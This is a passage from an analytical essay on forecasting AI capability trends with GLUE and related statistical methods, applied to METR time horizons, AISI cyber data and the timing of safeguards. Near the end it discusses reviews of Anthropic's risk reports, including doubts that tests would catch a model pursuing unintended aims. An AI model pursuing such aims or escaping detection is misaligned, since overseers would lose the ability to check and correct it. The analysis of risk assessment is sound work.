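The actual error never falls below 0.4, however many batches follow. A formal model can include the shared error as a separate term, and Moss's reanalysis partly does this by estimating the difficulty of individual tasks. An informal score could handle the shared error through blocks, but METR's record has no obvious equivalent of a storm to use as a block. Treating each version of the task set as a block would give only a handful of blocks.

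Approximations can also make a formal method incoherent. *ab posteriori ad priori* describes a program for astronomical data whose results seemed to depend on the order in which it received the datasets. This happened because the program approximated each result before passing it on. A forecaster who reduces last year's band to a median and two quantiles, then updates from those three numbers, risks the same problem, so refitting the whole record is safer.

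For a trend this simple, a forecaster loses little by writing down a formal error model with an explicit shared term. The model will be wrong in places, but critics can see where.

### Other ways to combine the curves

Four other methods can take the place of GLUE's cut-off and weights.

| Method | What the forecaster must supply | What the output means |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian model averaging | Prior weights for the forms, prior ranges for their parameters and a full error model | A probability, if one of the forms is true and the error model is right |
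| Stacking | A set of predictions of results that the curves had not seen | The mixture of curves that would have predicted those results best |
| Approximate Bayesian computation | A program that simulates the record, a measure of distance and a tolerance | An approximate probability, if the simulation is realistic |
| History matching | A variance for measurement error and another for the curve's own error | The parameter sets that the record has not ruled out |

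Bayesian model averaging weights each form in proportion to its prior weight times its marginal likelihood, which is the likelihood averaged over the form's prior range. This average equals the product of the probabilities the form gave to each result, given only the earlier results. Widening the range to include values that fit badly lowers the average, so the choice of range affects the weights much as it does in GLUE. Stacking instead chooses the weights that make the combined forecast score best on unseen results.

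Here is an invented comparison. Before METR measures each of ten new systems, a forecaster notes the probability density that a line and a quadratic give to the possible results. On seven systems, the line gives the actual result a density of 0.6 and the quadratic gives it 0.3. On the other three, the line gives 0.1 and the quadratic 0.4. Multiplying the densities puts the line ahead by exactly 2 to 1, so with equal prior weights, model averaging gives it 67%. Stacking chooses the weight w that maximises

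7 ln(0.6w + 0.3(1 − w)) + 3 ln(0.1w + 0.4(1 − w))

which comes to 63%. The two methods nearly agree, but they would not if the same pattern continued for 100 systems. The line would then lead by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000 to 1, and model averaging would all but discard the quadratic. Stacking would still give the line 63%.

Model averaging assumes that one of the candidates is true and that enough evidence would identify it. Stacking doesn't assume this, so it suits trends that nobody believes are exact laws. But its weights are not the probabilities that the curves are correct, and they are unstable with so few results. If the line had done better on eight of the ten systems instead of seven, its stacking weight would have risen from 63% to 87%. The weights also apply only as far ahead as the forecaster tested the curves, so a mixture that predicts the next release well may predict 2031 poorly.

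Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) is useful when a process is easy to simulate but its likelihood is hard to write down. The forecaster draws a parameter set from the prior, simulates a record with it, and keeps the set if the simulated record is within a chosen tolerance of the real one. The accepted sets follow the exact Bayesian posterior if the tolerance is zero and the simulator is perfect, but they only reproduce the prior if the tolerance is so large that every set passes.

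ABC's foundations have also been disputed. One critic called its inference mathematically incorrect and illogical, and Robert (2010) replied that the objections were aimed mainly at Bayesian statistics in general, not at the algorithm.

Nott, Marshall and Brown showed in 2012 that GLUE corresponds to a form of approximate Bayesian computation (ABC), even if its score is not a true likelihood. For example, a forecaster using limits of acceptability might accept every curve that passes within e doublings of each measurement and weight the accepted curves equally. A second forecaster who believes that each error is independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between −e and e would give the curves the same weights, because the likelihood of a curve is then (1/(2e))ⁿ if it passes within all n limits and zero if it misses any.

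Anyone who accepts the prior ranges, the candidate curves and that error model can therefore read a band built this way as a probability for the curve. Few people would accept the error model, because with e = 0.25 it implies that a miss of 0.24 doublings is as likely as no miss and that a miss of 0.26 is impossible. But the assumption is explicit, so a forecaster who dislikes it can replace it.

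A cut-off on the root-mean-square miss also matches an error model, in which all combinations of errors below the cut-off are equally likely. Adding a sixth measurement produces a model that contradicts the one for five, because if the forecaster ignores the sixth error, the other five do not follow the five-error model. Each band has a Bayesian reading by itself, but successive bands are incoherent because they rest on contradictory assumptions.

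Limits avoid this contradiction, because a new measurement can remove a curve but never bring one back. New measurements may still narrow the band slowly. In the five-point example, the most extreme quadratic forecast is 17e doublings from the central one. Another 995 measurements exactly on the trend within the same two years would not reduce that distance, because the same bent curve would stay within the limits at every measurement.

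ABC could handle METR's shared tasks without a formula for the correlations they create between results. The forecaster would simulate the whole measurement process: a trend in ability, systems that deviate from it, one set of tasks shared by all the systems, noisy human times, and successes and failures. They would then apply METR's estimation method to the simulated results. The simulated horizons would almost never match all the real ones at once, so the forecaster would compare a few summaries, such as the slope, the curvature and the scatter, and anything those summaries omit could not affect the forecast.

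**History matching.** Instead of weighting the curves that fit, history matching only rules out those that do not. For a measurement z and a curve's value m, it calculates the implausibility

I = |z − m| / √(V₁ + V₂)

where V₁ is the variance of the measurement error and V₂ is the variance of the curve's own error, which the forecaster must estimate. For a slow simulator that the modeller replaces with a quick approximation, a third variance covers the error in the approximation. The usual rule rejects a parameter set if I exceeds 3 for any measurement. The number 3 has a justification that a typical efficiency cut-off lacks: for any distribution with a single peak, at least 95% of the probability lies within three standard deviations of the mean. As with other limits on single observations, the rule becomes stricter as measurements accumulate, and it can reject everything.

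Suppose that in the five-point example the measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.3 doublings and the curve's own error has a standard deviation of 0.2. The combined standard deviation is 0.36, and a curve may miss each point by up to three times that, or 1.08 doublings. At t = 3, the straight lines that stay within this limit give forecasts between about 7 and 600 hours. The quadratics that stay within it give forecasts up to about 18 doublings above or below 64 hours, so they rule out almost nothing.

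A forecaster could still use history matching to rule out a particular ceiling or doubling time that is no longer compatible with the record. To claim that a threshold has a 10% chance of being reached by 2029, the forecaster would also have to weight the curve forms and the parameter sets within them, and with five data points most of those weights would rest on judgement.

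## Checking the band against later results

A forecaster can test those judgements with a hindcast, which means running the whole GLUE procedure on only the measurements available at a past date. The forecaster then counts how many of the later measurements fall inside the band. A 90% band should contain about 90% of them.

The forecaster should use the record as it stood on the chosen date, because METR has since revised some of its estimates for old systems. It is harder to work out which candidate curves the forecaster would have considered then. Epoch AI, for example, excluded later data when fitting the curves in its expanding-window test, but not when choosing which curves to test.

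A few later measurements are weak evidence about a band's coverage. If a 90% band is accurate and the measurements are independent, it will contain all of the next three 73% of the time. A band that is far too narrow, with a true coverage of 60%, will still contain all three 22% of the time. The measurements are also not independent. If growth speeds up in January, every system released after that will tend to score higher than forecast, so six misses may all result from failing to predict that one change.

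### Why width counts

A band from one second to a thousand years would contain every time horizon METR has measured, but it would be useless for planning. A hindcast therefore needs a score that penalises width as well as misses, and another band for comparison, usually the one around a simple trend line.

One such score is the interval score, which for a 90% band equals the band's width plus 20 times the distance by which the result falls outside it. Lower scores are better. The table gives this score for the five-point example, with widths, distances and scores in doublings. With the same cut-off of 0.25 above the best fit, the accepted straight lines give a 90% band of 35 to 118 hours, and the accepted quadratics give 4.6 to 885 hours.

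| Actual horizon at t = 3 | Score, straight lines | Score, quadratics |
|---|---|---|
| 64 h | 1.8 | 7.6 |
| 144 h | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| 500 h | 43 | 7.6 |
| 2,000 h | 83 | 31 |

The quadratic band contains the first three results but scores worse than the lines on the first. It does better only if the horizon ends up above about 144 hours or below about 28 hours. A forecaster who reports only coverage would miss that the extra width worsens the score when the simple trend holds.

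### The S-curve of November 2025

The S-curve in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* is a good case to check because it implies a definite ceiling. In its formula, H = K / (1 + e^(−k(t − m))), K is the ceiling, and growth in minutes per day is fastest at the inflection, t = m, where H is half of K. The fit included systems released up to 19 November 2025 and put the inflection at 6 June 2025.

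OpenAI's o3 came out before that date, in April, and Grok 4 came out after it, in July. Their horizons were 1 hour 32 minutes and 1 hour 50 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Linear interpolation between them gives a horizon of about 1 hour 43 minutes on 6 June, which implies a ceiling of about 3 hours 26 minutes.

The reported error also limits how high the ceiling can be. A mean squared error of 27 over 15 systems totals about 411 square minutes, so the curve cannot miss any single system by more than about 20 minutes. The curve can be no higher than 2 hours 10 minutes when Grok 4 came out, and it must be lower in June, so its ceiling must be below about 4 hours 21 minutes.

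METR had already measured a horizon half a doubling above the estimated ceiling. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with METR's David Rein, gives 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. METR posted that result on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the S-curve paper. Since METR's revisions have moved horizons by more than half a doubling, a forecaster using limits of one doubling would still have kept the curve.

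In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. In May, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Comparing these figures directly with the ceiling of 3 hours 26 minutes would be unfair, because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion gives about 5 hours 20 minutes.

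That is at the bottom of the 95% interval for Opus 4.6, which runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. It also matches the lowest of Barry's alternative estimates for that system, which is based on private tasks and corrected for noise. Opus 4.6 was therefore strong evidence against the S-curve but did not rule it out. Mythos Preview is harder to reconcile with the curve, because even the highest possible ceiling, scaled up to 6 hours 45 minutes, is below the bottom of its interval.

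### Whether GLUE would have kept it

Whether a curve is kept depends on the scale used to measure its errors. In minutes, the S-curve has a Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency above 0.97. The efficiency of METR's exponential must be below 0.96, because its mean squared error was 340 and all 15 horizons were shorter than three hours, which limits their variance. A forecaster who scored in minutes with a cut-off of 0.97 would have kept the S-curve and rejected the exponential, a few months before later measurements contradicted that choice.

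This particular S-curve fails when measured in doublings. The best line through o3, Grok 4 and GPT-5 climbs about 0.36 minutes a day. An S-curve with that slope at its midpoint and a ceiling of 206 minutes doubles roughly every 100 days early on. Extending it back in time gives GPT-4 a horizon of under a minute, but METR measured about 4 minutes. It also gives GPT-2 a horizon of about a thousandth of a second.

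Rejecting the S-curve whose low ceiling proved wrong would not have removed all S-curves from the band. Others, with ceilings of ten or a hundred hours, would have passed, and many of them are still consistent with the 2026 results.

The same paper's second model, which has separate S-curves for base ability and reasoning, is even harder to judge. Its curve for reasoning has an inflection point in June 2026, and its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until early July, so the spring results can't be used to choose between them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities in METR's updated plot were still growing exponentially by November. This is evidence against a plateau in mid-2026, at least for tasks a computer can check.

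### Whether the other curves covered the result

Forecasts from simple trend lines were also too low. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025), written in August 2025 just after GPT-5's release, gave doubling times of about 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days for the longer record. The table extends each trend from GPT-5's horizon on METR's newer scale (about 3 hours 32 minutes) to the dates when METR posted the later results.

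| | Claude Opus 4.6, 20 February | Claude Mythos Preview, 8 May |
|---|---|---|
| S-curve, rescaled ceiling | 5.3 h | 5.3 h |
| Doubling every 210 days | 6.8 h | 8.7 h |
| Doubling every 185 days | 7.4 h | 9.9 h |
| Doubling every 135 days | 9.7 h | 14.5 h |
| METR's estimate (95% interval) | 12 h (5.3 to 66) | At least 16 h (8.5 to 55) |

A band made of the three lines would have missed both of METR's central estimates. Yet each line passes inside both measurement intervals, so neither result rules any of them out. The slowest line is only just inside the interval for Mythos Preview. Release dates came before the posting dates, since METR needs at least a week or two for an evaluation, and using a date ten days earlier would put that line below the interval.

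Allowing curved fits would have widened the band enough to cover the later results. In the five-point example, the highest accepted quadratic was 2.2 times the trend half a year after the last measurement and 3.1 times the trend after nine months. Applying the same factors above and below the 185-day line gives a band of about 3.4 to 16 hours for February and 3.2 to 31 hours for May. Both estimates fall inside, but so does the failed ceiling of 5.3 hours, because a band this wide excludes very little.

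*METR time horizons now 10x year* estimated tenfold annual growth from measurements up to early 2026. Starting from GPT-5, that rate gives time horizons of 12 hours in February and 20 hours in May, an excellent match to the later results. But including it would spoil the hindcast, because nobody could have estimated it from the August 2025 record.

AI 2027's faster-than-exponential curve was too high by more than a doubling. A commenter in the same thread as tdo's figures read it as giving an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, but the best measured value was still only 1.5 hours the following April. The S-curve and all three trend lines were too low, and having errors in both directions is a fair argument for keeping several forms of curve.

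### Forecasts that people wrote down

Forecasts with a date on them can't be adjusted in hindsight. In mid-January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, forecast what the longest 50% time horizon would be at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. She set the median a little above the long-run trend in case the recent pace was faster.

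Seven weeks later she guessed that the true figure would exceed 100 hours by December, if METR could still measure it. The May estimate for Mythos Preview was already above her 20th percentile, but did not show that the top of the band was too low.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The survey asked respondents to forecast the longest 80% horizon by the end of the year. The record at the time was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters (people with strong track records at forecasting) and 3 for the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview.

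Going from 1.5 to 3.5 hours in 255 days means doubling about every 209 days. The superforecasters' median therefore matches the long-run pace almost exactly, although the faster pace had begun about two years earlier. Doubling every four months from 1.5 hours would have given more than six hours over the same period.

Their longer forecasts also look slow. The median superforecaster expected the 80% horizon to reach eight hours in 2028, and the median expert expected this in 2030. Even if the horizon doubles only every seven months from the May result, it will reach eight hours around the end of February 2027.

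Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Three of his formal forecasts fell within his intervals and two were much too slow. He had predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but AI reached 94% by September. His forecast for METR's 80% horizon, six hours by year end with a range of roughly five to nine, seemed on track in October.

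Todd traces many of his early errors to his choice of trend. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster pace since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between the old pace and the new one. A GLUE user would have kept both trends, with the faster one forming the upper part of the band. The median might have been just as wrong, but readers would have seen from the band how much higher the result could be.

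The errors were not always large and in the same direction. For 2025, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, at 40% against an actual score of 40.7%. The median was also about right for RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, but 20 percentage points too low for Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills. Forecasters who were well calibrated on some benchmarks one year could still miss the acceleration in the next. Since they all missed the same acceleration, their errors are weaker evidence than the same number of independent errors would be.

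Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median forecast was that AI would solve an open problem of Millennium Prize difficulty in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. No cut-off or weighting of horizon curves would have predicted that date, because the record contained no earlier successes of this kind to fit a trend to.

### Too few long tasks

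New measurements should gradually rule out some of the accepted curves, but METR's test suite had few tasks left that could do this. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take a human 16 hours or longer. Cotra counted 19 that take more than 8 hours, of which Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and 4 reliably.

Five tasks can reveal little about a system's horizon. GPT-5's chance of success fell from 80% on 25-minute tasks to 50% on tasks of 2 hours 17 minutes. With a success curve that steep, a system with a 16-hour horizon would solve about 42% of 24-hour tasks, and one with a 64-hour horizon about 69%. On five such tasks, the first system would average 2.1 successes and the second 3.4, but chance alone would move each count by about one in either direction.

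METR's six attempts at each task add little information, because repeated attempts usually end the same way. The 14 tasks between 8 and 16 hours help more, but only if the success curve keeps its assumed shape for longer tasks. A fourfold difference in horizon can therefore go almost undetected. In the five-point example, even the most extreme accepted quadratic takes nearly a year after the last measurement to differ from the trend by a factor of four, so less curved ones would go undetected for longer.

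The later points have other errors too. ErnestScribbler found that counting failed human attempts raises METR's horizons by 28% to 47%, or up to about half a doubling. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's human testers were more skilled on the harder tasks, but the published data aren't enough to check this. Since a hindcast compares the band with METR's estimates, the forecaster should add measurement error to the band before counting how many later points fall inside it.

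Missing points can also distort the check, because slow curves will look better than they are if the systems that are hardest to measure drop out of the data. METR warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models. When it last updated the list, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had no published horizons.

The November update by Kinniment and colleagues should restore some of this power, because it includes tasks that take humans far longer than the original ones. Newsroom America reports that it also includes work requiring judgement, where the models did worse. METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. To use the new tasks in a hindcast, a forecaster will need older systems' scores on the same tasks, because otherwise the effect of changing the tasks can be mistaken for a change in the rate of progress.

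### When every curve fails

Twenty years after introducing GLUE, Beven and Binley reviewed the method and retested their first example, the 1992 application of a distributed model to the Gwy catchment at Plynlimon in Wales. They used a larger sample of parameter sets and a wider range of fit measures, and concluded that there were good reasons to reject the model for that dataset. They considered this a positive result for research because it creates a demand for better models or data. But they saw an ethical problem in basing practical decisions on a model's predictions when there is evidence for rejecting the model.

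Someone forecasting AI progress could reach the same position. Smooth curves fitted to the whole record since 2019, with tight limits, might all fail around the 2024 bend. The cause might be a missing form of curve, faulty measurements, or limits that are too strict for the number of points. The failure would not mean that AI progress had stopped or was unpredictable.

The 2024 bend also appears in a separate record, the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the misfit more likely comes from a missing curve form, such as a two-piece line, than from the measurements. If a misfit appeared only after METR changed its tasks, and the index kept to its earlier trend, the measurements would be the more likely cause.

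Once the forecaster adds a form to fix the failure, the points that prompted the fix no longer count as a test. The forecaster must test the new set of curves on later systems and should record the date of the change so that readers can tell fitted points from predicted ones.

Until then, weighted quantiles from the rejected curves would give a false impression of precision. The forecaster can still publish the latest measurement with its error and say in which direction the curves failed, which is useful to readers even without a percentage. If all the curves fell below the newest systems' results, their dates for future thresholds are probably too late.

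## Using the band to forecast a dangerous capability

Forecasters usually draw a band for a dangerous capability to help someone decide when a safeguard must be ready. The safeguard might be a filter that blocks requests for help with a weapon, tighter security around a model's weights, or a scheme for patching software faster. If it is ready too early, the developer pays for it and turns away legitimate users unnecessarily for some months, but if it is ready too late, people can misuse the capability in the meantime.

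### Why the early edge decides

This example uses the five invented horizons again and assumes that a system becomes dangerous at a horizon of 64 hours. Each month of having the safeguard too early adds a loss of 1 unit, and each month too late adds a loss of 19 units. F is the weighted share of accepted curves that have reached 64 hours by the planned date. The calculation treats the weights as probabilities, although GLUE does not guarantee that they are.

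Postponing the safeguard by another month costs 19 units if AI has already crossed the threshold and saves 1 unit if it hasn't. Postponing therefore pays only while

19F < 1 − F

or while F is below 1/20. The safeguard should be ready at the date by which 5% of the curves, by weight, have crossed. If being late costs k times as much as being early, the general rule is F = 1/(1 + k).

With a cut-off of 0.25 doublings and equal weights, 5% of the accepted quadratics cross the threshold within 13 months of the last measurement, and half cross it within 24 months. Planning for the median date instead of the 5% date would avoid an average of 7.5 months of unneeded protection, but it would add 3.3 months of exposure, a loss of 62 units. Overall, the median plan is 55 units worse.

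The table shows how many months after the last measurement the safeguard should be ready. As in some of the earlier bands, it leaves out the rule against decline.

| Cut-off, in doublings | Late costs the same as early | Late costs 3 times as much | Late costs 19 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 24 | 20 | 17 |
| 0.25 | 24 | 17 | 13 |
| 0.5 | 24 | 13 | 9 |

When being early and being late are equally bad, the cut-off doesn't change the date in this example, because loosening it adds fast and slow curves symmetrically. When being late is much worse, changing the cut-off moves the date by months. Someone who thinks being late is 3 times as bad as being early and uses a cut-off of 0.5 gets the same date as someone who thinks it is 19 times as bad and uses 0.25. Choosing the cut-off is therefore partly a value judgement, even if the forecaster presents it as a technical setting.

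The same is true of the weight on each form of curve. At a cost ratio of 19, a form with 5% of the total weight can set the date alone if its curves cross the threshold first. In Moss's reanalysis, giving all four trends equal weight instead of using only the linear one moves the early edge of the band for a 125-year horizon from about mid-2031 to the start of 2029.

Safeguards also take time to build. If this one takes a year, the 0.25 cut-off leaves one month before work must begin. With the 0.5 cut-off, work should have begun three months before the last measurement.

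Real costs are unlikely to rise by the same amount every month. For example, a single theft of model weights could do most of its damage at once. A different cost function would change the exact percentile, but the early part of the band would still matter most whenever being late is much worse than being early.

### Trends in cyber capability

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tracks the length of cybersecurity tasks that AI can complete. The tasks in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* require a model to find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained systems. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It fitted an exponential curve to the 80% horizons of the best models at each date.

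In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months. That estimate relied on only a few models, but it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one of them was left out. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends.

The range of 4.1 to 5.0 months shows that no single model was responsible for AISI's February estimate of 4.7 months. The range is much too narrow to serve as a band for the future pace, since AISI's previous estimate, in November, was 8 months. An eightfold rise in the horizon would take 12 to 15 months at doubling times within the range, compared with 24 months at the November pace.

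Other researchers also find that the pace depends on the period the data cover. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, applied METR's method to offensive cybersecurity with ten professional experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the best models in that study had a 50% horizon of about three hours. For software tasks, *The perilous state of frontier AI* gives a doubling time of about three months from METR's 2025 data alone, and cites METR's warning that extrapolations from short periods are not robust.

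| Trend | Data used | Doubling time | Time for an eightfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, cyber, 80% success | Estimate of November 2025 | 8 months | 24 months |
| AISI, cyber, 80% success | Late 2024 to February 2026 | 4.7 months | 14 months |
| Lyptus Research, cyber, 50% success | Since 2019 | 9.8 months | 29 months |
| Lyptus Research, cyber, 50% success | Since 2024 | 5.7 months | 17 months |
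| METR, software, 80% success, fitted by AISI | Since late 2024, without Mythos Preview | 4.2 months | 13 months |
| METR, software | 2025 only | 3 months | 9 months |

The curves in the table are all exponentials, so it leaves out most of the uncertainty about the curve's shape. Even so, someone preparing for an eightfold rise could get a date anywhere from 9 to 29 months away, depending on which series and starting year they choose.

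The latest cyber measurements barely constrain the fast curves. AISI has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. A system that solves 80% of such tasks would have about a one in four chance of solving all six, and one that solves only 61% would still have a 5% chance. The result therefore doesn't establish even 80% reliability on long tasks, but it is also consistent with a horizon far beyond 12 hours.

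AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, because without the limit the success rates are too high to calculate a horizon. AISI says this understates what the models can do, and that recent models gain the most from a larger token budget. So the trend for an attacker who can pay for more tokens would be higher than AISI's and probably steeper. An attacker who can retry may not need 80% reliability, so the horizon at a lower success rate could be the relevant one.

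In a more realistic test, AISI gave models initial access to simulated company networks and had them attack. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed one network in 6 of 10 attempts and another, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. The networks had no active defences, so these results don't show what would happen against a defended company. Because the newer version completed a network that the earlier version hadn't, a model's release date is an imprecise marker of its capability for a forecast.

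AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a simpler measure, the share of apprentice-level cyber tasks that models complete, which rose from about 10% in early 2024 to about 50%. Two scores can show that progress was fast, but they can't constrain the curvature of a fitted curve. A forecaster would need the scores from the dates in between to do that.

The date also depends on whom the safeguard is meant to stop. A developer's own filter must be ready when its model crosses the threshold. A defence against attackers using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's filters, isn't needed until those models cross it too. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had previously been 6 to 10 months, so a forecaster who adds the gap to the date for frontier models should allow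 for it shrinking further.

### Biology and AI research

A forecaster can't draw a GLUE band for biological assistance without repeated measurements on a common scale. Developers often study it through uplift trials, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the company has seen concerning results in such trials and has blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for bioweapons. These reports are a reason to have safeguards now, but a forecaster can't extrapolate a trend from them.

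Applying the software trend to biology would be risky, because time horizons in the two fields may not be similar. METR found that time horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, a gap of about two years at one doubling every four months.

A safeguard can also be in place on time and still not work. A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters against misuse. Anthropic then took a worse view of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. In the cost example, such a gap would count as eleven months of lateness, and no capability forecast could have prevented it.

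The most direct measure of the automation of AI research is how much faster research goes with AI than without it. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic considers its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. This is a single estimate with an upper bound, based on the company's assessment of itself. The article, a commentary on Anthropic's risk report, also says that Anthropic still rates the risk from automated research as low, but is less confident in that rating because its best task-based evaluations have saturated.

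It is hard to convert a time horizon into a research speed-up. METR would need to know how long people spend instructing the AI, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code themselves. It suggests collecting this from screen recordings or coding-tool logs. Without this data, a forecaster has to guess the horizon at which research would double in speed, and that guess can shift the forecast date as much as the choice of curve does.

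### Thresholds without numbers

To turn a capability trend into a date, a forecaster needs a threshold on the same scale. AI companies' safety frameworks, which set out the capabilities that call for stronger safeguards, rarely include one. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defined its highest level of AI self-improvement numerically, as a generational improvement in models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. But it described its levels for biological, chemical and cyber threats in words, such as giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat.

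Even the number for self-improvement is hard to use as a warning. A company can confirm several months of progress at five times the old speed only after those months have passed. A forecaster could use a time horizon as an earlier indicator, but would have to justify the link between the time horizon and the speed of progress.

Thresholds also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons. A band drawn for an old threshold doesn't apply to a new one, and if a company relaxes a threshold after its models approach it, the forecast date will move later even though the models haven't changed. A forecaster should keep reporting the date for the old threshold as well.

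AISI avoids these problems by not forecasting a threshold. It says its evidence doesn't show when AI will reach any particular threshold, or how the capabilities would translate to real systems with defences. Anyone who uses its doubling times to set a deadline is making both of those inferences themselves.

### How far present evidence can rule out risk

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports test a different kind of claim, that today's models are safe enough. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims nobody intended. The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions.

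Their shared best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of any confidence in the safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

An invented calculation shows why that last doubt matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and the tests never raise a false alarm. A clean result lowers that chance to about 0.6% if the tests would catch such a model 95% of the time, but only to about 7% if they would catch it 30% of the time.

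A conclusion that depends on limited capability also stops holding as capability grows. A band could help here, because its early edge gives a date by which the company should have a better argument. The slower curves in the band don't help set that date.

Even people with extensive access can find it hard to tell whether a model has already crossed a threshold. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR (2026) had previously found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was "very low".

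METR saw extensive non-public data for the November work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore can't fit a curve to the redacted evidence, and a forecaster who predicted the crossing date has no agreed outcome to check it against.

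Under the cost ratio of 19, the safeguard is due now if the chance that AI has already crossed a threshold is above 5%. METR gave no percentage, but "plausible" would normally mean more than 5%. Companies set early-warning thresholds below the level of real danger, so being late for one should do less harm than being late for the danger itself, which would lower the ratio. Even at a ratio of 3, a chance of one in four would be enough to make the safeguard due now.

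### A loose cut-off or a strict one

The cost example seems to favour a loose cut-off. If the record doesn't rule out a fast curve and being late would be very harmful, leaving that curve out is a bet that it is wrong. AISI's experience supports this, since a forecaster who had kept only curves close to an 8-month doubling time in November 2025 would have excluded the 4.7-month pace that AISI estimated three months later and the still higher results that followed. Anthropic also lists among the limitations of its case on misalignment that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale".

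However, a loose enough cut-off will keep curves that support almost any alarm. With a cut-off of one doubling in the five-point example, the safeguard would be due five months after the last measurement, even though the horizon measured then was only a sixteenth of the dangerous level. A forecaster could produce an even earlier date by allowing more curvature. Readers may take "a 5% chance within five months" as a finding from the measurements, when it comes mainly from the forecaster's choice of which curves to keep.

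To check whether the record constrains the early edge, the forecaster can double the range of curvature from which the curves are drawn, keep the limits the same, and recalculate the edge. If it moves a lot, the record does not constrain it. The fast curves may still deserve attention, but the forecaster should present them as a scenario and give a reason for it, such as AI speeding up its own development.

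Even if the band is accurate, a planner who always prepares for the 5% date will be too early 19 times out of 20. That is the right policy if being late is 19 times as bad as being early, but people may stop listening to the warnings after the first few. If the band is also too wide, the planner will be too early even more often, and people will have good reason to stop listening.

Loosening the cut-off can make the forecast less cautious. Suppose 100 equally weighted curves pass a strict cut-off and 5 of them cross the threshold by 2028. A looser cut-off admits 100 more, of which only 2 cross by then. The share falls from 5% to 3.5%, so the 5% date moves later. This can happen when most of the extra curves are slow, for example if the forecaster has drawn many S-curves with low ceilings. The forecaster should therefore report the accepted curve that crosses earliest as well as the 5% date.

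With a strict cut-off, the surviving curves all follow the measurements closely, so a critic can't dismiss an early date as the product of a curve that barely fits. A company is also more likely to bring a safeguard forward for a date that stays in the band under a strict cut-off than for one at the edge of a much wider band.

But a strict cut-off requires a close fit to measurements that are often wrong by a factor of two. This is particularly harmful for the highest measurements, where the tests are running out of hard tasks. If AISI's token limit lowers recent models' scores more than older models', a strict cut-off will reject the curves that describe an attacker with a large budget. The band would then be narrow because the forecaster ignored known errors, and its earliest date would be too late.

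A strict cut-off may also reject every curve. Beven and Binley's ethical worry about acting on a rejected model is more serious when the decision concerns a weapon or a large cyberattack. But the company can't delay the decision until there is a better model, because it would go without the safeguard in the meantime.

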